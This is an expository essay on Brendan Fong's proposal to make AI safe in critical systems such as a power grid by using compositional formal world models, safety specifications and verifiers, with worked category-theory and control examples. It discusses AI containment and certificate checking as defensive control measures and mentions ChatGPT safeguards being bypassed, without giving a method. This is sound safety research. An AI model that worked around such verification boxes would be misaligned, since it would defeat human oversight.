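# Brendan Fong on compositional formal world models as a basis for AI safety

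## Fong's argument and the safety proposal it supports

The mathematician Brendan Fong argues that before people can safely let AI act in a critical system, they need a shared, precise model of the system that they can inspect. His main example is a national power grid. With such a model, the people responsible for the grid could agree on what an AI must never do to it, and a computer could test the AI's plans against that agreement before anyone carried them out. Fong thinks the tools for building these models can come from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that studies how things relate and combine.

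Fong is chief executive and co-founder of the Topos Institute, a non-profit research institute with offices in Berkeley and Oxford. His Topos Institute staff profile, *Brendan Fong*, lists a doctorate in computer science from Oxford, postdoctoral work in systems engineering and mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, and a textbook, *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*. Climate change drew him into graduate study through an environmental project started by the mathematical physicist John Baez, who later taught him.

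Topos develops mathematics and software for what Fong calls "collective sense-making". In a March 2025 interview with Eric Gilliam for the newsletter FreakTakes, he said he wants a tool like the spreadsheet, but one that lets users describe the world in the concepts they already work with, without having to turn everything into numbers. Foundations, companies, private donors and government research agencies fund Topos. Baez (2025) wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) largely funds Topos's UK branch. Topos's work for ARIA is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aims for the kind of safety guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Because ARIA funds Topos, Fong has a stake in the approach he recommends.

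### Guaranteed safe AI, on a power grid

Safeguarded AI belongs to a family of proposals that its programme director, David Dalrymple, and sixteen co-authors named "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) begins with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. The paper compares AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. For AI in safety-critical settings, Dalrymple and colleagues want something closer to that theory, built from a world model, a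 safety specification and a verifier.

Fong's example of the UK power grid is a good test case for all three. He imagines AI systems that help distribute load across the grid and advise on where to build new power stations. A serious failure, whether from an accident, a natural disaster or an attack, could do economic damage across the country and kill people.

The world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the grid and its surroundings behave, including how the AI's actions affect them. davidad and Lynch (2023), in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, give an idea of what it would contain ("davidad" is Dalrymple's pen name). Instruments report voltages and currents. Beyond the instruments lie the transmission lines, the demand for power at various prices, and the weather, which decides how much wind and solar power there is. The model has to answer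 questions of the form

$$\Pr\big(Q(x(t)) \mid o,\ \mathrm{do}\ a\big)$$

where $o$ stands for the observations, $a$ for an action such as shutting down a station, $x(t)$ for the course the grid then takes, and $Q$ for a yes-or-no question about that course, say whether any region loses power. The "do" matters. In past records a station may have been off because demand was low, and anyone reading the records naively would conclude that switching it off is harmless. The model must predict what happens when somebody switches it off on purpose.

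The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it might cap the yearly chance of a regional blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Fong makes much the same point when he talks about negotiating constraints.

The verifier checks whether the system meets its specification relative to the world model. It can work from a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof, that can be checked without trusting its source. The AI itself can therefore stay a black box, which is a large part of the proposal's appeal. Baez describes the programme as a mathematical box around a powerful genie, and he reads Dalrymple as designing the box and leaving the genie to others.

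The proposal includes a model of the world because most of the harms people care about depend on what a program's outputs cause, although the outputs themselves are much easier to check. For example, a verifier could establish that a power grid controller never orders more than a certain change in load, but whether a permitted change blacks out a city depends on the lines, the weather and how much electricity everyone else is using.

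However, every guarantee holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe for $n$ steps, then we can be at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ confident that the plan is safe in the real world. For a grid controller that acts once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, a one-in-a-million chance of the model being wrong each hour gives a lower bound of about 99% over the year. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the bound falls to about 42%, even though the proof is just as valid.

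The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities, and at level 4 there is a formal proof that the model is faithful to the laws of physics. Fong's transparent model, which experts build together, comes closest to level 3.

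### Why the proposal needs a modelling language

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. A national power grid is harder to model because it requires several kinds of mathematics that are usually implemented in separate software. Current varies continuously, switches are on or off, weather is random, and a saboteur's behaviour is uncertain in a way that no sensible probability captures. davidad and Lynch list eight such complications. They also object to the usual practice of defining a model only by the code that runs it. Nobody can have much confidence in "100,000 lines of mathematically ill-specified Python" in a situation where nobody has ever run the code.

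The framework that davidad and Lynch want would give every model an exact meaning, even a model too large for any computer to solve. That meaning would be the standard for judging faster approximations, including those that machine learning supplies. The framework, which they call a "meta-ontology", would have to include the vocabularies of many sciences and adapters between them.

Dalrymple does not expect existing methods of checking models to scale. He expects AI to help search for certificates, and he thinks that search relies on a good compositional framework for world models. (A compositional model is built from parts by stated rules, so that people can work out facts about the whole from the parts and how they join.) He considers this framework the crux of the project. "And I do think that is the hard part, actually!" he wrote, adding that he would tackle it first. This is a judgement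 about research priorities, and he offers no proof of it. One could as easily argue that the hard part is modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they suggest specifying a range of possible behaviours instead.

Category theory provides the mathematics of joining and translating. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow. Every object also has an arrow that does nothing. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, Wolchover (2026) uses the example of chess, where the objects are legal positions, the arrows are moves, and successive moves compose into a longer arrow. A functor translates one category into another while preserving composition. For example, one could translate each chess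 position into the number of pieces left on the board, and each run of moves into the number of captures in it. Joining two runs and then counting the captures gives the same total as counting the captures in each run and then adding. A modeller wants the same assurance when translating a diagram of a grid into equations one piece at a time.

davidad and Lynch call category theory "the only conceptual technology and intellectual tradition of sufficient maturity and breadth" for the job. That is a bold line for a post whose central steps are conjectures. They say in the same post that they do not yet know which kind of categorical structure the work will need, and that the programme could occupy a large community for decades.

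### The argument in five premises

Fong did not present his case to Gilliam as a chain of premises. The following is a reconstruction:

1. AI will increasingly act in critical systems, where failure could be catastrophic.
2. Using it safely there requires people to negotiate constraints in accessible terms, over a model of the system that is precise, transparent and verifiable.
3. No one discipline holds that model, so people must combine overlapping models from several.
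4. Category-theoretic tools can combine them without forcing everyone into one language.
5. Testing an AI's proposals against the combined model, with the help of automated reasoning, yields strong evidence that they are safe.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 come from a single answer about Topos's project for ARIA. Premises 3 and 4 come from discussion of aircraft and the climate elsewhere in the interview.

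The aircraft example is as much about remembering why design decisions were made as it is about mathematics. Thousands of people design a passenger jet, each group has its own piece and its own early guesses, and the reasons for decisions get lost. Gilliam remarked that manufacturers keep long-retired engineers on retainer in case a question comes up, and Fong agreed that present technology preserves this kind of understanding badly. His climate example is water, which both oceanographers and atmospheric physicists study. The physicists care much less about ice and much more about vapour and cloud, and a single concept in oceanography may be a web of relationships in atmospheric physics. Fong wants software that keeps track of such translations, and Topos is currently attempting this with CatColab, its collaborative modelling software. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) described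 moving models between languages as still a plan, intended to let collaborators work together without settling on a single language.

These examples support premise 3 well, and the premise also applies to a power grid, since engineers, meteorologists and economists each have part of the relevant knowledge. Premise 4 is weaker, because in the interview Fong describes what Topos is trying to build, not what it has already done for a grid. Oceanographers and physicists can learn a great deal from a partial match between their terms, but for a safety check, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Even good translation between disciplines can't add effects that only experts from an omitted discipline know about.

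The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Fong asserts more than he argues for. He says an appropriately precise model is "one thing you need". Dalrymple and colleagues' paper contains a case against relying on tests that would support him. Fong's own contribution is his emphasis on people, which Topos's ARIA project shares. *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) describes stakeholders, domain experts and computer aides in that project working together to design an "explainable and auditable model" of the environment in which an AI will operate. David Jaz Myers leads the project, and the description does not list Fong among its team. The project's mathematical framework is an early form of the double operadic theory of systems, a general account of how systems join together.

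In Fong's account, a team runs the AI inside a sandbox made from the formal model and checks the model and constraints with tools such as theorem provers. This gives the team "very strong pieces of evidence (almost guarantees)" that the system is safe enough to deploy. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept less than a full proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, but they require a number, and Fong doesn't give one. His wording is arguably more honest for a system as messy as a grid, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough and who would decide.

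The argument is also limited to AI that does a definable job in a system that people can model. Dalrymple sets a similar limit. In an interview that Baez quotes, he says he is aiming at a middle period, when AI is too powerful to release freely but people can still contain it. They would use the contained AI to develop special-purpose agents, each with guarantees for a particular context.

### Where the view came from

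Topos's contact with AI safety researchers goes back at least to May 2021, when it held an online summit with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the mathematics of keeping smarter-than-human AI beneficial. Hirsh explains the attraction in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. Safety research depended on ideas such as agency, control and flourishing that nobody had yet put into good mathematical form, and category theory had a history of describing structures that are hard to reduce to numbers.

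Several of the later themes were already there. Myers lectured on ways of modelling the world, including one that allows many models to disagree and makes handling the disagreement part of the model. Sophie Libkind, now his collaborator on the ARIA project, spoke about composing systems that change over time. Dalrymple appeared in an introductory conversation with Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to Topos. Fong is not among the lecturers Hirsh lists. Hirsh also noticed that when a safety researcher posed a problem, someone, often a category theorist, would take apart its central concept instead of trying to solve the problem. The grid example is much more concrete than anything in those conversations, because between 2021 and 2025 the question moved from what agency is to what a particular machine might do to a particular network.

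Fong described the dangers of AI most explicitly after the Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good, which he co-directed in December 2023. In three days, 42 delegates from governments, universities, non-profits and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind cut 170 candidate questions down to 12 and wrote a 74-page report. In his account of the conference, *SCAI* (Topos Institute, 2024), Fong writes that if people design and deploy AI badly, it could push people out of their jobs and communities, entrench bias and inequality, damage the environment, bring about industrial accidents with enormous death tolls, and "perhaps cause irreparable harm" to humanity as a whole. He does not rank these harms, but industrial accidents are the closest to his grid example.

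He also saw the conference as similar to Topos's software. For each question, the delegates had to write down the background assumptions, the exact wording and what would indicate progress, and everyone could see the shared drafts as they changed. Disagreements were easier to work on once they were written down. This is the same idea as premise 2, applied to people and documents instead of equations. The conference's 2025 successor focused on research priorities in AI safety and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI* (2025).

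### Since the interview

The 2025 interview is still the fullest statement of Fong's position, and he has added little in public since. In late November 2026, the newest item on his Topos profile was a link to Wolchover's March 2026 article. In it, Fong describes categories as "ways of organizing logical structures" and says that David Spivak, his co-founder, hates miscommunication more than anything, but neither remark is about AI. On Safeguarded AI, Wolchover quotes Matteo Capucci, a category theorist who works on the programme, and names his colleague Amar Hadzihasanovic as another member. ARIA has changed its plans for the programme since the interview.

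The interview did not address why people should work on formal models themselves if language models can write them. Evan Patterson, Fong's colleague at Topos, took up this question in September 2026 in Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*. He argues that language models make code easy to produce, but that they tend towards the easiest solution and lack the shared assumptions that hold an engineering team's work together. He also argues that people who only review the output are more likely to miss mistakes than people who build, because building forces them to confront problems. He proposes a stricter modelling language with a type checker, a program that enforces the language's rules and rejects whatever breaks the agreed structure. People can revise the language when it no longer fits. He adds that giving up direct work on formal models would weaken "human capability and agency".

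Patterson is writing about modelling in general, from spreadsheets to scientific models, and does not mention power grids, but the point bears on premise 2. A verifier would accept a valid certificate even if no one understood the world model behind it. Someone still has to judge whether the model resembles the actual grid, which requires being able to read it.

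## How a compositional modelling language works

A shared modelling language has to handle different descriptions of the same thing. Fong's example is water, which oceanographers and atmospheric physicists describe differently. He told FreakTakes that factors such as sunlight and wind speed may matter more in one description than in the other, or mean something different. He compares the word "water" to the heading of a database column, which has no meaning by itself. In one model the word gets its meaning from precipitation, cloud cover and snow, and in another from what plankton need.

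The big climate models make it hard to translate between such descriptions. Thousands of scientists have written their millions of lines of code over half a century, often in low-level languages such as FORTRAN. Fong objects that the code is procedural. It lists the steps a computer should carry out, and a reader can't easily recover the scientific concepts behind them. He wants declarative models, which state what is true of a system and leave the steps to software.

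Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) gives the example of a rocket designer who assumes that a fin is perfectly rigid. The designer's equations depend on this assumption, but the program that solves them handles only numbers, so a later user may not know to redo the calculation for a fin that bends. A declarative model can include the law for a resistor, $V = IR$, as written, whereas a procedure would have to fix in advance which of the three quantities to compute from the other two.

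### An epidemic in two pieces

A small epidemic shows how people can build a declarative model from parts. The diagrams here are Petri nets, which consist of places that hold things and transitions that use up things from some places and put things into others. The places are susceptible people ($S$), infectious people ($I$) and recovered people ($R$). Suppose that an epidemiologist draws infection and a hospital doctor draws recovery:

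$$S + I \to 2I \qquad\qquad I \to R$$

An infection uses up one susceptible and one infectious person and produces two infectious people. To join the diagrams, the modellers declare that the $I$ in one is the same as the $I$ in the other. The result has three places and two transitions. In *Double Categories of Open Systems*, Baez calls this way of joining systems the variable sharing paradigm.

The joined diagram has no numbers in it yet, and no notion of time. One standard way to supply them is to assume that each transition happens at a rate proportional to the product of the amounts it uses up. With an infection rate of 0.0003 and a recovery rate of 0.1 per day, the diagram becomes three differential equations:

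$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -0.0003\,SI, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = 0.0003\,SI - 0.1\,I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = 0.1\,I$$

If 990 people are susceptible and 10 are infectious, there are 0.0003 × 990 × 10 = 2.97 new infections a day and 0.1 × 10 = 1 recovery, so the number of infectious people grows by 1.97 a day.

The modellers could also have written the equations first and joined them afterwards. The infection diagram alone gives $dI/dt = 0.0003\,SI$, and the recovery diagram alone gives $dI/dt = -0.1\,I$. Adding the two contributions to the shared variable $I$ produces the same equation as before. The translation from diagrams to equations is a functor, so both orders give the same equations for every pair of diagrams.

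Now suppose a health ministry starts vaccinating 1% of susceptible people a day. The modellers add a third transition, $S \to R$, at a rate of 0.01 per day, which moves 9.9 people on the first day. A reviewer sees one new arrow and one new number. The infection and recovery terms don't change, and the total stays at 1,000 because an arrow takes people from one place and puts them in another. In ordinary code, a programmer could subtract the vaccinated people from $S$ and forget to add them to $R$, which would wrongly reduce the total.

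The new arrow also makes it easy to see the assumption that vaccinated people are as immune as recovered people, because it puts them in the same group. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) shows a modeller importing a finished epidemic model and adding a vaccination transition that leads instead to a separate place, $V$.

The same diagram can have a second meaning, in which people fall ill or recover one at a time and at random. The daily rates then become the odds of what happens next:

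| Transition | Rate | People per day | Chance of being the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, $S + I \to 2I$ | $0.0003\,SI$ | 2.97 | 21% |
| Recovery, $I \to R$ | $0.1\,I$ | 1.00 | 7% |
| Vaccination, $S \to R$ | $0.01\,S$ | 9.90 | 71% |

An event occurs on average every hour and three-quarters. The choice between interpreting the model as differential equations and as a random process matters most when numbers are small. Without vaccination, and starting with one infectious person among 999 susceptible people, the differential equations predict growth from the first moment. In the random version, that person has a 25% chance of recovering before infecting anyone, so the outbreak may never start.

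Both predictions come from one diagram, and a second functor gives it the random interpretation. People can therefore debate the model's structure (who can infect whom, and what vaccination does) separately from whether to model averages or random outcomes. But each interpretation also adds its own assumptions. Both of these add the assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which the diagram does not show.

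### CatColab

CatColab, Topos's modelling software, applies this separation to many kinds of diagram. A user chooses a "logic", Topos's word for a modelling language, writes a model in it, and runs analyses on the model. The software stores each language's definition as data, using a mathematical object called a double theory. A double theory lists the kinds of things and arrows that a model may contain and the rules for combining them. Developers can then build one tool for joining models and use it for many languages.

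Causal loop diagrams are one of the simpler languages. A model has variables connected by arrows, which are either positive (more of this leads to more of that) or negative (more of this leads to less of that). Two negative arrows in a row combine into a positive one. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) starts with a two-variable model in which prey feed predators and predators eat prey. A user imports it twice, once for rabbits and grass and once for foxes and rabbits, and merges the two rabbit variables into one. The arrows from foxes to rabbits and from rabbits to grass are both negative, so more foxes mean more grass. This conclusion follows from the two copies and how they are joined, though neither copy contains it.

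By default, CatColab treats each model as a category, in which an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C compose into an arrow from A to C. This suits causal influence, but not every science. In an epidemic model, for example, a flow from susceptible to infectious and a flow from infectious to recovered do not make a flow from susceptible to recovered. Patterson (2026), in *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, concedes that many quantitative models "cannot be usefully seen as categories" and proposes a looser kind of model for them. Topos's decision to change the framework to suit the models is a healthy sign, but it also suggests that nobody yet knows how many such changes a power grid would require.

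CatColab has developed quickly. In May 2025, Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) described it as being at "an early alpha stage". At the start of 2026, users could join models only in its simpler languages. CatColab added joining for Petri nets in March, and Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) announced in June that every language in CatColab supports joining by shared variables. In early November, v0.6 was still the latest release announced on Topos Institute's blog.

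The languages now include database schemas, biochemical regulatory networks, causal loop diagrams, Petri nets, stock-flow diagrams (which show quantities and the flows between them) and systems of polynomial differential equations. Depending on the language, CatColab can simulate a model, display the equations behind the simulation, search for feedback loops or generate database code. For a Petri net, it can also run a random simulation or check whether the system can ever reach a given state from a given starting point, which is the closest of these analyses to a safety check.

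There is some evidence that separating models from their meanings saves work. The March 2026 release added an interpretation of Petri nets and stock-flow diagrams in which the total quantity can change. According to Topos Institute's *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 2* (2026), one researcher took this from idea to public feature in a matter of weeks, with 1,059 lines of code added and 927 deleted.

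Several people can edit a model at once, as in Google Docs, and mix formal declarations with ordinary prose. In its 2024 post on declarative models, Topos Institute warned that people who edit a document together may hold different assumptions without realising it. It imagined an edit history that would show that Eve changed a constant from 3.0 to 5.0 on Thursday because new measurements had come in from the lab. Version 0.6 added a timestamped edit history that users can step through. This shows a team when a constant changed, but they can find out why only if somebody wrote down the reason.

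For Fong's climate example, the largest gap is in combining models written in different languages. The project's home page, Topos Institute's *CatColab*, still lists tools for combining models "even in different logics" as future work. Modelling oceans and atmospheres also requires partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space as well as time. Topos and its collaborators have separate software for these, called Decapodes, but in July Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, still described integrating it as a challenge. In the *CatColab* code repository, the developers ask users not to store anything critical or sensitive in CatColab. CatColab can currently combine models written in the same language, so it supports premise 4, that category theory can combine models without forcing everyone to use one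 language, mainly as a promising design.

### The double operadic theory of systems

Systems can be joined by sharing variables or by feeding one system's output into another, as when a controller reads a power station's output and sends back a command. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) covers both in a single framework. Baez reports in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that ARIA kept this theory when it narrowed the programme's mathematical work.

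The theory starts with a system's interface, the part of it that other systems can observe or affect. In the recovery diagram, the interface is the shared place $I$. For a power station, it might be the commands the station receives and the output it reports. A system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface.

The language also has composition patterns, which are plans for connecting interfaces. A pattern is separate from the systems that fill it. In the epidemic example, the pattern is "two systems share one variable", and a modeller could replace the recovery diagram with a detailed hospital model without changing the pattern or the infection diagram. Filling a pattern produces a new system with its own interface, which can help fill a larger pattern. Mathematicians call a collection of patterns that nest in this way an operad, which is where the term "operadic" comes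 from.

The theory also includes maps from one system to another. Suppose a modeller splits infectious people into the young ($I_1$) and the old ($I_2$), and both groups recover at 0.1 per day. There are $0.1(I_1 + I_2)$ recoveries a day, which depends only on the total. The modeller can run the detailed model and add up the groups, or add them up first and run the simple model, and get the same answer. Adding up the groups is therefore a map from the detailed system to the simple one. If the old recover at 0.05 per day instead, ten infectious people could produce from 0.5 to 1 recovery a day depending on their ages, so adding up the groups no longer gives a map.

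The detailed system has two variables in its interface and the simple system has one, so the map has to change the interface too. Many other useful facts about systems can be expressed as maps of this kind. A trajectory, which is one possible history of a system, is a map from a clock into the system, and a clock has a different interface from an epidemic. A Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that engineers use to show that a system settles down, is a map out of the system.

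The word "double" refers to two directions of composition. Systems join along patterns in one direction, and maps follow one another in the other. The axioms make the two compatible, so if two teams each simplify half of a model, and their simplifications agree where the halves meet, the results combine into a simplification of the whole. This would be useful for a power grid, where nobody could simulate every station in full detail. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) have since applied similar ideas to safety proofs about joined systems.

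Earlier frameworks had some of these pieces. Libkind and Myers explain that the original operadic approach had composition patterns but no maps between systems. Baez and others added maps in 2017, but only between systems with identical interfaces. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis allowed the interfaces to differ, but his approach made the composition patterns harder to see. It also gave every system an input side and an output side, though a power line has no natural input side because current can flow either way. The new theory keeps the patterns explicit and allows maps between systems with different interfaces.

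Most of what Libkind and Myers prove concerns how to build such theories. They work through Petri nets and a simple kind of input-output machine in detail, and they give general recipes that cover differential equations and some kinds of random decision process. They also show that a suitable translation between the ingredients of two theories yields a translation between the theories themselves, and that this translation respects joining. They write that it is "not always possible" to characterise the behaviour of a whole from the behaviour of its parts, although one can often derive some of the whole's behaviours and then study the difference.

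Random behaviour is particularly hard to model compositionally. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, describes random trajectories as an open problem for Myers's earlier version of the theory and offers a solution. The solution assumes that two parts are independent once we know what is happening at their shared interface. For example, two power lines might fail in every storm and at no other time, with storms on 1% of days. If the interface includes the weather, the joined model correctly has both lines failing on 1% of days. If the modellers leave the weather out, the model treats the failures as unrelated and has both lines failing on only 0.01% of days. Wang calls the use of compositional modelling for safer AI "still hypothetical at this stage".

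It is also unclear how well the theory and the software fit together. In an online discussion in March 2026 (Baez and Chaudhuri 2026), Baez said that two big questions for his epidemiology group were whether CatColab could become its new platform and how compatible that would be with the double operadic theory, in "actual software, not just math".

### What joining does not settle

Even the small epidemic model behaves differently from either of its parts. With infection alone, all 1,000 people end up infectious, and with recovery alone, nobody does. With both processes and no vaccination, the equations give a peak of about 304 infectious people at once, after which the epidemic dies down and leaves about 59 people who never caught the disease. The equations for the whole follow mechanically from the parts, but finding the peak requires solving them.

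A combined system can behave in surprising ways even when its parts have no effect on each other. Wehbe (2026), in *Composition of attractor lattices*, studied attractors, which are sets of states that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby. In one of his examples, two quantities independently grow from any positive starting value towards a limit of 1. The combined system has an attractor made up of the states where at least one quantity has reached 1. No pair of conditions, one on each quantity, can describe this set, because a state belongs to it if either quantity has reached 1. Wehbe reports that taking unions recovers all such missing attractors when time is continuous, but not always when time is discrete.

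Petri nets have a similar limitation. In a review of work by Baez and Jade Master, Hirokazu Nishimura notes their theorem that the map from a net to its reachable states is only "lax". This means that composing what two nets can do separately may leave out things the joined net can do, because tokens can cross the boundary, come back and cross again. A safety check that relies on this composition could therefore miss harmful states.

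In principle, modellers can avoid the loss by keeping a complete account of how each part would behave under every possible outside influence. In slides for a 2025 talk, Myers presents solving differential equations as a map that preserves joining when these complete accounts are kept. But the complete account for a power station would be enormous, and the people who run a grid want short answers, such as whether the voltage settles down, and those answers may not combine.

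A second objection is that places with the same name can mean different things. Suppose the epidemiologist's $I$ stands for people who can infect others, which lasts five days on average, while the doctor's $I$ stands for people who are ill, which lasts ten. Each diagram is correct on its own, and the software will join the two places because their names match and both hold people. But the joined model then uses the doctor's recovery rate of 0.1 per day where the epidemiologist needs 0.2, so it has the number of infectious people growing by 1.97 a day instead of 0.97. The mathematics guarantees that the modellers have joined the places correctly, but they need medical knowledge to decide whether to join them at all. The same goes for "water", where the mismatch would be harder to spot.

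Topos Institute accepts most of this. In the 2024 post, it states that interpreting a computer's output will always need some informal reasoning. Its *Work* treats disagreement between perspectives as inevitable and calls for a culture "mindful of where technology cannot substitute for what must be done by people". This answer is sensible, but it means giving up on the formalism certifying a translation by itself. Experts from both fields have to agree that their terms match, and the software can then enforce that agreement.

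It can also test the agreement against data. Patterson's essay for Ink & Switch describes a database of American airline tickets in which each flight belongs to one direction of a journey, and each direction belongs to a ticket. Each flight also has its own link to a ticket, so the two routes from flight to ticket should lead to the same ticket. Once a user adds that rule, a type checker tests it on every record. Language models proposed further rules, and many but not all of them held. An epidemiologist and a doctor could similarly require that everyone in $I$ be infectious on the day in question, and hospital records might soon show that the rule fails. On a power grid, this method would help least with major blackouts, where Fong's argument most needs it. Major blackouts are rare, so a mismatch that matters only during one could pass every test on the existing records.

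## From a model to a checked safety claim

A proof about the model covers every storm and equipment failure that the model allows for, including ones that have never happened, which a test against past records would miss. This is the main attraction of premise 5, in which a team tests an AI's proposals against a formal model before anyone carries them out.

Suppose the experts have agreed on a model of the grid, and an AI offers to run part of the grid. People state what the AI's controller must achieve. The AI proposes a controller with a certificate, which is then accepted or rejected by a small program that everyone trusts.

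### Stating the specification

Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she wrote as programme director in May 2026, gives one example of a specification: an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a controller $\pi$ and a world model $M$, one could write it as

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{blackout} \mid \mathrm{do}\ \pi) \;\le\; \Pr\nolimits_M(\text{blackout} \mid \text{do nothing}) + \delta$$

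where $\delta$ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance of a regional blackout each year without the AI, and $\delta$ is 0.1 percentage points. A controller with a 2.05% chance passes and one with a 2.2% chance fails. The comparison means that a controller does not fail because of storms that would have caused a blackout anyway.

People still have to decide what "doing nothing" means. If it means that human operators carry on as they do now, the chance of a blackout might be about 2%. If it means that nobody balances supply and demand, a blackout is almost certain and nearly any controller would pass. The baseline also comes from the model. If the model wrongly puts it at 4%, a controller with a 3.9% chance of a blackout passes, although it nearly doubles the true risk.

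Specifications can also describe order and timing, for instance that power returns within an hour of a line failing, with at least 99.9% probability. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that it be possible to satisfy a specification completely. An AI told to keep the risk below a cap has nothing more to gain once the risk is below it, whereas one told to make electricity as cheap as possible can always gain by cutting the safety margin a little further.

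### Finding and checking a certificate

If the claim is that a system settles at a desired operating point, the certificate can be a Lyapunov function, which must be zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system runs. Once such a function is found, nobody has to simulate every possible future, because the system approaches the operating point as the function falls towards zero.

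*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a way to find such functions by guessing and checking. A learner, usually a neural network, proposes a function that meets the requirements on a sample of states. A solver then uses algebra to search all the states at once for one where the function fails. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to its sample and tries again.

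For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the distances of two voltages from their targets, and suppose they change at the rates

$$x_1' = -x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad x_2' = -x_2.$$

The learner tries $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. At the sample points (1, 0) and (0, 1), $V$ is falling at a rate of 2. But the solver finds the point (1, 1), where $V$ is rising at a rate of 2. The learner gives $x_2$ more weight and proposes $V = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$. Now $V' = -2x_1^2 + 6x_1x_2 - 20x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the target, so the solver finds no counterexample and the search ends.

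The voltages were stable all along, although the first attempt at a proof was wrong. A team that requires a certificate will therefore sometimes reject a safe controller because nobody has found the right function.

Nobody has to trust the learner, since a bad guess fails the check. The checker can be very simple. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. Solvers are much larger programs, but some can write a proof of their answer for a small checker to verify. Ammann includes these proofs among the certificates that the programme should support.

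When the checker accepts the proof, it has established only that the controller meets the specification if the world model holds. The team must also make sure that the controller running on the grid is the one in the proof. Ammann raises this problem for regulators, who would need good reason to believe that a vendor's proof is about the system they are approving. A later software update would need a new proof.

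Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A level 8 method can show how much of the space of possible situations it has not covered. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and this limit is certain to be correct relative to the model. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Fong's "almost guarantees" would fit level 8 or 9, and the difference between those levels matters if the uncovered situations include the dangerous ones.

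### Joining proofs about parts

A checker that listed every state of a power grid would soon run out of time. Ten quantities with 100 possible levels each have $10^{20}$ combinations, and a national grid has far more than ten quantities. Certificates avoid listing the states, but they become harder to find as a system grows. To address this, one can prove something about each part and join the proofs the way one joins the models, but only under certain conditions, which a small example can show.

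Take two power stations, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the distances of their outputs from target. Each station corrects itself, and each also feels an outside influence, $u_1$ or $u_2$:

$$x_1' = -2x_1 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = -3x_2 + u_2.$$

With no outside influence, both return to target. Let $V_1 = x_1^2$ and $V_2 = x_2^2$. Since $2xu$ is never more than $x^2 + u^2$, each station satisfies a bound that an engineer can prove without knowing anything about the other:

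$$V_1' \le -3V_1 + u_1^2, \qquad V_2' \le -5V_2 + u_2^2.$$

Now connect the stations so that each feels the other's deviation, with $u_1 = x_2$ and $u_2 = x_1$. The bounds become $V_1' \le -3V_1 + V_2$ and $V_2' \le -5V_2 + V_1$. Adding them, the total $V = V_1 + V_2$ satisfies

$$V' \le -2V_1 - 4V_2 \le -2V.$$

The total shrinks by at least 86% in each unit of time, so the joined system is stable.

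Next, make the links three times as strong, with $u_1 = 3x_2$ and $u_2 = 3x_1$. The joined equations have the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 3 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $(-2)(-3) - 3 \cdot 3 = -3$. In a system with two variables, a negative determinant means that deviations grow in some direction. Here they double about every 1.3 units of time. Neither station has changed, and each is still stable by itself. The local bounds are still true too, but they now add up to $V' \le 6V_1 + 4V_2$, which is compatible with growth, so a checker would refuse the proof.

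Engineers therefore can't safely combine statements like "this station is stable". They need statements that include the interface, such as "this station's deviation shrinks as long as the influence from its neighbour is small enough", and then they have to check that the neighbour's influence is that small.

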